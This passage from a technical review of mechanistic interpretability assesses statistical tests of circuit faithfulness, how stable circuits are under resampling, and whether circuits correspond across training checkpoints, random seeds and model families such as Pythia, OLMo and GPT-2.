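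The independence test removes the circuit from the model. If the circuit alone performs the task, the scores of the remaining model should be unrelated to those of the full model. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with a statistic that also detects non-linear dependence. They then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times, measuring the relationship after each shuffle. The circuit fails if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a stronger relationship than the real pairing. This standard is demanding because a circuit could fail when both sets of scores depend on something incidental, such as how common the names in a sentence are.

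For minimality, the experimenter needs to know how little an edge can matter before it counts as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues get that standard from "inflated" circuits:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average change in its score, ignoring the direction.
2. Take the original circuit again and add a random path from the model's input to its output, with at least one new edge. This is an inflated circuit.
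3. Remove one of the new edges and record the change in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The results show how much the score changes when the experimenter removes an edge that is presumably useless.

Each edge in the original circuit should matter more than 90% of these added edges do. An edge counts as unnecessary if there is enough evidence that it doesn't, and a single unnecessary edge makes the whole circuit fail. Testing many edges would produce some failures by chance, so Shi and colleagues divide the 5% limit by the number of edges. For a circuit with 1,041 edges, the size of the IOI reference circuit, an edge fails only if its result has a probability below about 0.005%.

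### Results for six published circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to circuits that other researchers had used to evaluate search methods. Two come from compiled Tracr models, one that calculates the share of the letter x and one that reverses a sequence. The Induction circuit, from a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, continues repeated patterns, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The others are the Docstring, IOI and Greater-Than circuits.

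In the table of results, the figures in brackets are the percentage of prompts on which the circuit outscored the model. Shi and colleagues report that each circuit outperformed random circuits of the size given in the last column, as a share of the full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | More faithful than random circuits of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
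| Reversal (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass | 30% |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Disputed | 30% |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail | 90% |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail | 90% |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass, but their equivalence result is uninformative. They match the full model exactly by design, so neither ever outperforms the other and the equivalence test can't be run. The paper is inconsistent about the Docstring circuit. The main text describes it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter significantly more than the added ones.

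Besides testing minimality, Shi and colleagues measured how much of each circuit was unnecessary by removing edges, starting with those that mattered least. The Greater-Than circuit could lose about half of its edges without becoming less faithful, and the IOI circuit could lose about 20%. This supports Conmy and colleagues' warning that hand-found reference circuits probably contain unnecessary edges.

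Every head in the IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' more lenient minimality test, which allowed for backup heads. Shi and colleagues' test removes one edge and leaves the rest of the circuit working, so an edge to a backup head can look useless even though it matters when the main heads fail.

A circuit passes each of the three tests if the experimenter finds no convincing evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real fault. The prompts for the Induction circuit came from only 40 passages of text, so its passing the independence test is weaker evidence than it appears. With enough prompts, almost any circuit in an ordinary trained model would fail, because no small part of such a model behaves exactly like the whole. The strict tests are therefore better for detecting imperfections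 in a circuit than for judging whether it is good enough to be useful.

### What beating random circuits means

Shi and colleagues therefore added a sufficiency test, in which the circuit only has to be more faithful than random ones. They build a random circuit by following random paths from the model's input to its output until the paths contain a chosen number of edges. They draw 100 such circuits and compare each one's faithfulness with that of the circuit under test.

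Unlike a pass on the strict tests, a pass on this test is positive evidence for the circuit, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random ones. To reject it at the 5% level, the circuit has to win at least 96 of the 100 comparisons. Winning 95 isn't enough, because a circuit with a true success rate of 90% would do that well about 6% of the time.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, although the IOI circuit has only about 3% of them. This is possible because the random circuits still lack 10% of the edges, some of which will matter. If each edge were included independently with a probability of 90%, the chance that a random circuit contained all 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit would be 0.9^1041, or about 1 in 10^48. Random paths don't include edges independently, but the calculation shows why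 even a very large random circuit is almost certain to be damaged.

The same arithmetic explains why the Induction circuit, which did best on the strict tests among the trained models, beats random circuits only when they keep up to 30% of the edges. The circuit is small and comes from a tiny model. A perfect circuit with ten edges would lie inside about 35% of random circuits that keep 90% of the edges, and those random circuits could be just as faithful. The 90% and 30% in the table therefore don't show which circuit is better. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing how often a random circuit is as faithful as the candidate with how often it contains the candidate. If the candidate is the mechanism, the two frequencies should be about equal. They are closer to equal for Induction than for Docstring, although both circuits beat random circuits of the same size.

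The method of drawing random circuits matters as much as their size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 Pythia circuits with 100 random ones that had the same number of edges, and the real circuit outperformed the random ones every time. However, they drew the edges one by one without requiring them to connect. Their circuits in Pythia-1.4B contain about 2.8% of the edges, so a random circuit of that size keeps any given three-edge route from input to output about once in 45,000 draws. Most random circuits of this kind can carry very little information, which makes them easy to outperform. Random paths of the same size are a harder test because they always connect the input to the output.

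Tests against random circuits also differ in how they measure circuit size. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that its circuits are 80% more faithful than random circuits of up to 60% of the model's size. It measures size in attention heads, in some cases at particular positions, rather than in edges. A random 60% of the heads includes both ends of a connection between two heads only 36% of the time, so this 60% isn't directly comparable with 60% of the edges in Shi and colleagues' test. MIB's random control differs from both because it averages over circuits of ten sizes.

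Shi and colleagues also compared removing the candidate circuit with removing a random circuit of the same size. When they drew the random circuits from outside the candidate, removing the candidate did significantly more damage for all four trained models' circuits. When they drew them from the whole model, the Docstring circuit no longer passed the test.

Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI and Greater-Than circuits did more damage than removing the entire model when they substituted values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they substituted zeros. This may be because corrupting everything leaves the model roughly neutral between the answers, while corrupting only the circuit leaves opposing components intact, which push the score past neutral. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

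If a circuit beats random circuits, it isn't an arbitrary piece of the model, but it may still not have the right edges. The Greater-Than circuit, for example, passes easily with about twice as many edges as it needs. The test also doesn't show what the method would output on a model that had learned nothing, which requires a control with an untrained network.

### Measuring whether the same circuit comes back

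To compare two circuits for the same task, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index, J, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Values in between are lower than many readers would expect. If two circuits of 100 edges share 70, they contain 130 different edges between them, so J is 70/130, or 0.54. They would have to share at least 89 edges to reach 0.8.

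Random circuits share some edges by chance. If two circuits each contain a randomly drawn proportion p of the model's edges, they share about p² of the edges and together cover about 2p − p². The expected index, shared edges divided by edges covered, is therefore about p / (2 − p). For circuits with 5% of the edges, this is 0.026. In GPT-2 small, each such circuit would have about 1,625 edges, and the two would share about 81. The chance level rises with circuit size, to 0.18 at 30% of the edges and 0.33 at 50%. An overlap of 0.33 could therefore be strong evidence of agreement between circuits with 5% of the edges, but it is no evidence of agreement between circuits with 50%.

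Méloux and colleagues used the index to measure how much circuits depend on the prompts. They studied IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They mainly used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. The experimenter draws prompts at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some prompts then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.

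They made 100 such datasets for each task and model, ran the full EAP-IG search on each, and compared every pair of circuits. The table shows the average overlap, the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's), and the number of edges EAP-IG returned in a single run.

| Task | Model | Edges, single run | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
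| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

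These overlaps are far above chance, which is about 0.0003 for two circuits of 20 edges in GPT-2 small, but they are too low to treat a single circuit's list of edges as established. An overlap of 0.67 means two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges, and 0.33 means they share half. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement reaches that, and it consists of one edge. Without it, the table's average falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

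Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, but their Llama results are weak evidence for this. The circuits are so small that replacing one edge out of seven lowers the index from 1 to 0.75. Many of them also don't reproduce the model's behaviour. On IOI they give a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, so the results may only show that circuits that don't match the model are unstable. Equal instability in circuits with a low error would be more worrying, but the GPT-2 result on IOI suggests that they vary less.

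New prompts from the same generator gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap, with an average overlap of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Fresh prompts should vary at least as much as resampled ones, so the datasets seem to have differed in other ways. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error on IOI was 0.66 with the bootstrap but only 0.15 with newly generated prompts, and resampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

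### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, without gradient estimates. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its average, even on a task as uniform as IOI. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

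Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but selecting edges magnifies what remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method keeps the 20 edges with the largest effects, and that the 20th and 21st have true effects of 0.050 and 0.048. If each estimate is off by about 0.005, the two edges will often swap ranks from one sample to the next. An edge with an effect of 0.5 will be selected every time. The overlap can therefore be low even when the most important edges are selected in every sample.

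The search settings affect which circuit is found at least as much as the prompts do. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-trained Llama model, using the same data but changing the gradient estimate, the way of combining prompts and the substituted values. They compared each result with the median circuit, the one most representative of the seven. On Greater-Than, the overlap was as low as 0.086, although six of the seven circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20.

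On IOI, five of the seven circuits had an identical error of 0.69, though they contained between 3 and 12 edges. The error may have stayed the same because none of these circuits had much influence on the output. The matching errors therefore don't show that several different circuits do the task equally well, since showing that would require circuits that do the task well.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

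In the four larger Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied (160 million to 1.4 billion parameters), every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the inputs used to find it. Their copying task had five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a control sample). They ran each condition three times with new words and prompts, so the runs also show how much a circuit varies with the sample.

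The table compares the overlap between runs on the same band with the overlap between different bands. The chance level follows from the average circuit size.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Same band, new prompts | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.183 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.066 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.022 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
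| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.048 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.014 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, two ACDC runs on the same kind of word overlap by only 0.39, so an overlap of about 0.37 between one run on rare words and one on common words is weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms. The differences between the last two columns are too consistent to be due to chance, but they are very small compared with the variation that new prompts alone cause.

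To test whether the circuits work differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each one on the other bands' prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. But circuits found on rarer words reached 92% on more common ones, while circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. They attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rare words contained more edges. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the direction of the difference reversed in four of the five models.

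They also measured how much the edges specific to one band help on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, they started with the edges common to all five conditions. Adding one band's own edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. In every model, the gain on the band itself equals the full difference in accuracy between the common edges and that band's whole circuit. The added edges may therefore have included some that several bands share, which would make the result less surprising.

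An experiment that doesn't use circuits gives better support. The experimenters took the activations at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted them into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. At that point in the computation, at least, the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common words.

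A failure to find separate mechanisms is weak evidence that none exist if the tests would have missed them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where two mechanisms exist. They trained ten small transformers to either copy an earlier token or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLPs.

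In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Circuits for one rule scored 58% on the other rule, where guessing would score about 50%. These results show that the procedure can detect a clean separation in a tiny model. It might still miss two mechanisms that share most of their components. It might also miss mechanisms that use the same edges at different token positions, because ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions together.

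The scoring method can also hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including ones that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, scoring the common edges this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to nearly that of the full model. Many different sets of edges would look equally faithful under this rule because it adds the same extra connections to all of them.

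### Many explanations that fit equally well

More prompts would remove some of this variation, but if several circuits are correct by the chosen standard, even unlimited data wouldn't single out one of them. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that a network can have several valid explanations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and listed every valid explanation. They both found circuits and then interpreted them, and proposed algorithms and then looked for them in the network. Some networks contained several circuits that made no errors. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and a single network could match several algorithms. The number of valid explanations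 grew rapidly with network size.

Two incompatible explanations of a network can both fit its behavior. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and then ruling out the case where both are, or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A". Both procedures give the same output for every input, so only the intermediate steps can distinguish them. According to the 2025 study, even the usual causal tests on those steps can fail to rule out all but one procedure.

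These networks were small enough to search exhaustively, which nobody can do with a language model. The Pythia results are consistent with the same problem on a larger scale, but they don't prove it. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports both an unstable search and several equally good small circuits, but they leave open whether the models contain several independent routes to the answer. Testing that would require ablating several of the circuits and checking whether each route works without the others.

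### Whether a stable core remains

One reply to these results is that the important part of a circuit may stay the same while marginal edges change. The Jaccard index can't show this because it counts all edges equally. Losing an edge that carries half of the effect lowers the index by the same amount as losing one that carries a hundredth. Méloux and colleagues accept the point and say that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable "functional core" in their circuits.

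Their data give the reply some support. They collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the prompts and the settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit, so every search left out the same 98.6% of edges. But only 94 of the 464 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The two most frequent edges, present in 92% and 89% of the circuits, connect one late MLP to the next and that second MLP to the output. Late MLPs also matter in the hand-found Greater-Than circuit, where they raise the scores of larger numbers.

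The Pythia circuits show a similar pattern. Depending on the model, between 57% and 82% of the edges common to all five conditions appeared in all three runs, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG instead, most of the unstable ones fell close to or beyond the cutoff, as expected of marginal edges. The common edges also include most of the previous-token heads and induction heads, which other researchers had described years earlier. Induction heads use the output of previous-token heads to copy a repeated sequence.

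But the common edges alone aren't enough to do the task. They retain 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The core that recovers nearly all of the performance in the four larger models also includes edges found in only three or four of the five conditions. The model needs some of these extra edges to do the task, but different selections of them seem to work about equally well.

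A practical response is to run the search several times and keep the edges that most runs return. In the Pythia models, combining three runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repeating ACDC takes a lot of compute, since the 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or nearly ten hours each. Gradient methods such as EAP-IG take much less compute to repeat, but in the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits answered correctly no more than 15% of the time.

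## Comparing circuits across checkpoints, sizes, seeds and model families

Rerunning a search shows how stable a circuit is in one model, but most people who study GPT-2 small also hope to learn about other models. A list of heads is little help with that, because head 3 of layer 5 in one model need not correspond to head 3 of layer 5 in another. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 would change neither the sum of the outputs nor any prediction. Which head performs which function depends on the random starting weights, so there is no reason to expect the same function in the same-numbered head across two training runs. Checkpoints of a single run are an exception, because head 3 at step 10,000 developed from head 3 at step 5,000.

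### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott lists five things that circuits in two models might have in common. Induction heads illustrate most of them.

- The circuits may have the same function. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to B and raises its score, and researchers have found heads that do this in models of many sizes.
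- They may have the same position, either in the same layer or at a similar fraction of the model's depth. Induction heads tend to have similar relative depths.
- They may develop at the same time. Induction heads usually appear after a model has seen a few billion tokens.
- They may have the same relation to other components. An induction head, for example, depends on a previous-token head.
- They may have a similar configuration, meaning that their weights or activations occupy the same region of the space of possible values. Trott doesn't claim this for induction heads.

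Trott thinks two circuits must at least perform the same function to count as the same, and that this is probably the only strict requirement. Agreement on the other criteria makes the claim more convincing, and disagreement can be informative if it follows from a known difference between the models.

An attention head's function is the hardest property to establish. Researchers can see where a head attends by running the model once, but a head can attend to the right token without affecting the answer. They have to ablate or patch the head to show that it has an effect. Several studies comparing models measured only attention.

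### Four tasks through Pythia's training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked four tasks across the 154 checkpoints of the Pythia models. The first two are IOI and Greater-Than. In the third, the model chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't". The fourth is subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are". Small models can do all four, and earlier work had described how other models do them.

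They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint they scored every edge with EAP-IG and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores. They then searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the full model's performance, trying sizes from one edge to 5% of the edges.

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and all except the smallest ended at about the same level of performance. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn any faster. On IOI, the models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as fast as Pythia-160M.

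The heads that these tasks depend on also appeared at similar times. Tigges and colleagues measured how strongly each head in a circuit behaved like a known type, such as a name mover, and added up the scores. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, which learned Greater-Than immediately afterwards. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned IOI.

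Timing alone is weak evidence that the heads produce the ability, because much else changes in a model during its first few billion tokens. The timing is more convincing here because the same heads are the main contributors to the circuits. The shared timing may still be specific to Pythia. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often they help predict the training data, and all the Pythia models learned from the same data. Models trained on a different mixture of text might learn the same tasks at other times.

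### Whether the algorithm stays the same

For IOI, Tigges and colleagues also asked whether the model keeps using the same procedure. They first identified the circuit in the final version of Pythia-160M and found three steps that resemble those in GPT-2 small. Induction heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers to the right name. Alongside the name movers, copy suppression heads lower the scores of words that have already appeared.

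They then measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected heads:

share = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating all the heads that could influence that step).

Suppose we ablate every head before the name movers, let the change reach the output only through the name movers, and find that the logit difference falls by 4. If ablating only the S-inhibition heads in the same way lowers it by 3, their share of the total effect is 75%.

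The shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the final step. This also held in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although Tigges and colleagues tested only about a third of the checkpoints for those models.

This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm is the same across Pythia. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the mechanism, because a share of just over 50% means that heads missing from the description account for nearly half of a step's effect. The experimenters also reselected the heads at each checkpoint, keeping those that passed the test for their type and whose removal hurt the model's performance. A new route through other kinds of heads would therefore appear only as a fall in the shares.

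The larger Pythia models use duplicate-token heads for IOI, but Pythia-160M doesn't. Copy suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. In GPT-2 small, these heads (Wang and colleagues' negative name movers) lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, both names already have high scores when the heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one.

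Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in the range that Tigges and colleagues searched. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than correlation is significant.

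### Heads that lose their jobs

The outline of the IOI algorithm was stable, but the heads that carried it out changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), weakened towards the end of training as a head in the last layer grew stronger. The model's performance didn't fall in either case. Tigges and colleagues think other heads may compensate automatically, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, but they didn't test this.

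In a series of single-author preprints, Yongzhong Xu applied one method to several model families and found similar changes. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads through ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 small MLPs in each layer. It uses only eight of them for each token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

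The test prompts were random tokens in which some pair A B occurred and A appeared again at the end. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to B at least 50 times as much as it would under uniform attention. Such heads were present by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. OLMoE had them in its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion. The Pythia figure is consistent with the 2 billion that Tigges and colleagues reported, because Xu tested no checkpoint between about 1 billion and 6 billion.

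Xu compared the first set of induction heads in each model with the final set. The Jaccard index was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, so about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMoE, the two heads that were strongest at the start attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence about 160 times as much as they would have if their attention were spread evenly. By the end of training, this had fallen to three times or less.

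The index can be misleading for such small sets. In OLMo, the overlap is low only because heads were added; none dropped out. The final set has three heads, so the reported overlap means the first had one. But elsewhere in the paper, Xu reports that two of the final three were already present at that checkpoint, which would give an overlap of 0.67.

A head can also keep its importance after it loses the attention pattern. When Xu ablated the heads that had lost it, those that had become duplicate-token heads still mattered for induction, while those that had become attention sinks, which mostly attend to the first token regardless of the text, no longer did. A list of heads based on attention therefore overstates how much the working circuit changes.

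Further training doesn't always replace heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) describes a 124-million-parameter model that finished training on one collection of web text and then continued on another. The same five induction heads were present before and after the second phase. However, that phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens of similar English text, so it was an easy test of whether they would persist.

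### What an overlap should be compared with

A low overlap between two checkpoints is a sign of change only if reruns on a single checkpoint overlap more, as with the word-frequency bands in Pythia. A simple way to allow for both chance and rerun variation is to calculate

relative agreement = (J(between) − J(chance)) / (J(rerun) − J(chance)),

where J is the Jaccard index. For ACDC on Pythia-1.4B, with a chance level of about 0.01 and a rerun overlap of 0.39, an overlap of 0.37 between checkpoints would give 0.36/0.38, or 0.95, which is almost no sign of change. If reruns overlapped by 0.80, the same 0.37 would give 0.36/0.79, or 0.46, and the circuit would have changed substantially.

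Tigges and colleagues compared the components in each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints and found that circuits in larger models were more stable over training, while those in Pythia-70M and 160M fluctuated. Some of the fluctuation probably comes from the circuit search. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts, EAP-IG circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small had an overlap of only 0.67, even though the model was unchanged. If the search is less consistent in small models, their circuits will look less stable even if training changes them no more than it changes circuits in larger models.

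The turnover of induction heads is harder to explain this way. A head near the cutoff might pass on one set of prompts and fail on another, but a fall from about 160 times to three times is far too large for that. Xu also varied the cutoff between 30 and 100 times, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

The Jaccard index isn't useful for comparing circuits between two seeds, because any match in head numbers would be a coincidence. Researchers have to compare other properties, such as the layer where a type of head appears or the damage from removing all heads of that type. Differences in these measures also have to be judged against how much the measures vary within a single model. If a model's strongest head appears in layer 3 with one set of texts and layer 4 with another, a one-layer difference between two seeds is no evidence that the seeds differ.

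### Different seeds of one model

Trott tested two of the five senses, position and time of development, on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). A head's score is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to its predecessor. In a sentence of four tokens, a head with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would score 0.7. Trott calculated the scores on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and took the highest-scoring head in every model at 16 checkpoints.

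In all 36 training runs, strong previous-token heads appeared around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher peaks. The correlation between two models' scores over training averaged 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

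These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The agreement on timing is better evidence, because if the onset depended heavily on the seed, some runs would have developed these heads several checkpoints earlier or later. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, however, which limits how precisely the timing can be compared.

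The position of the strongest previous-token heads varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, they were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly to be near the middle. The choice of text is unlikely to explain the variation, because heads behaved very consistently from one story to another.

These results concern only attention patterns, because Trott didn't ablate any heads. They don't show that previous-token heads have the same effect on the output in every seed, or that the heads belong to the same circuits.

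In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied attention heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" (food) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They measured the distance between the model's internal representations of "lamb" in pairs of sentences and checked whether it matched people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They also looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it.

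In the main release of Pythia-14M, disabling two heads in layer 3 reduced the model's match with human ratings significantly more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. This is causal evidence, but about a model that barely does the task. Its representations explained 15% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 52% for Pythia-410M. In the larger model, disabling the six most promising heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, and no effect on the final layers.

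Rivière and Trott then repeated the attention analysis in nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. Attention to the informative word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They ran the ablations only on the main release, so the heads in layer 4 may contribute differently.

This result shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the split between layers 3 and 4. The informative word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head would attend to it. When Rivière and Trott inserted words to make "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two layer-3 heads attended to "of" instead. The two studies may well have found many of the same heads in the same models.

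Circuits can also differ more widely between seeds. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters from six seeds, on children's stories mixed with a recall task in which the prompt gave a secret code and later asked for it. In one seed, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer made no difference. In a second seed, Xu's method selected four heads in the last two layers, and removing those cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

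Xu then removed the four first-layer heads in the second seed that had the same numbers as the important ones in the first. Accuracy fell to 25%, although a figure caption in the paper describes such swaps as harmless. Xu concludes that both seeds use these four heads and that the second also uses later ones. That would be an unlikely coincidence, because if exactly four of the 16 heads in a layer matter in each seed, the chance that they have the same numbers is 1 in 1,820. The randomly chosen comparison heads in the second seed came from the last two layers, so the result may only show that damage to the first layer hurts this model.

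Earlier work on neurons also found that only part of a model recurs from seed to seed. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, like head numbering, so they matched neurons by how closely their activations correlated on the same 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. The remaining neurons may still carry similar information in different combinations, which a search for one-to-one matches would miss.

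### Three families, one task

Models from different families differ in their training data and design as well as their seeds. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares how the final versions of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE do IOI and three other tasks. Xu selected heads by where they attend. For example, a candidate name mover attends from the last position to the right name more than to the wrong one. Xu then ablated each group of heads on 500 prompts. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

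| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy of the full model) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Candidate name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Candidate S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. The largest effects also exceed those of removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, for example, removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, compared with 18 for the name movers. The effect of OLMo's name movers is less certain, because removing random heads from that model lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.

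Xu concludes that researchers should find the circuit separately in each model. This is sensible, but the table is weaker evidence of three different algorithms than it first appears.

One reason is that accuracy combines two abilities, choosing between the names and producing a name at all. OLMoE scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its accuracy is only 58.6% because some other word often scores higher than both. Removing previous-token heads raised its accuracy by 26 points, and nearly all of that gain must come from prompts where the intact model produced some other word. OLMoE looks more like GPT-2 small when judged by logit difference, the usual measure for IOI. Removing its S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but hardly changed accuracy.

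The Pythia column also seems to conflict with earlier results. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy suppression heads account for over 70% of the final step of IOI in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but in Xu's experiment, removing the name movers from Pythia 1B made it more accurate. The two groups of heads are probably different, because Tigges and colleagues required a name mover to copy names and to lower the logit difference when ablated, while Xu required only that it attend to the right place. Xu's results also suggest that the later heads matter, since removing the candidate name movers and S-inhibition heads together reversed Pythia's preference, from a logit difference of 4.00 to −0.47.

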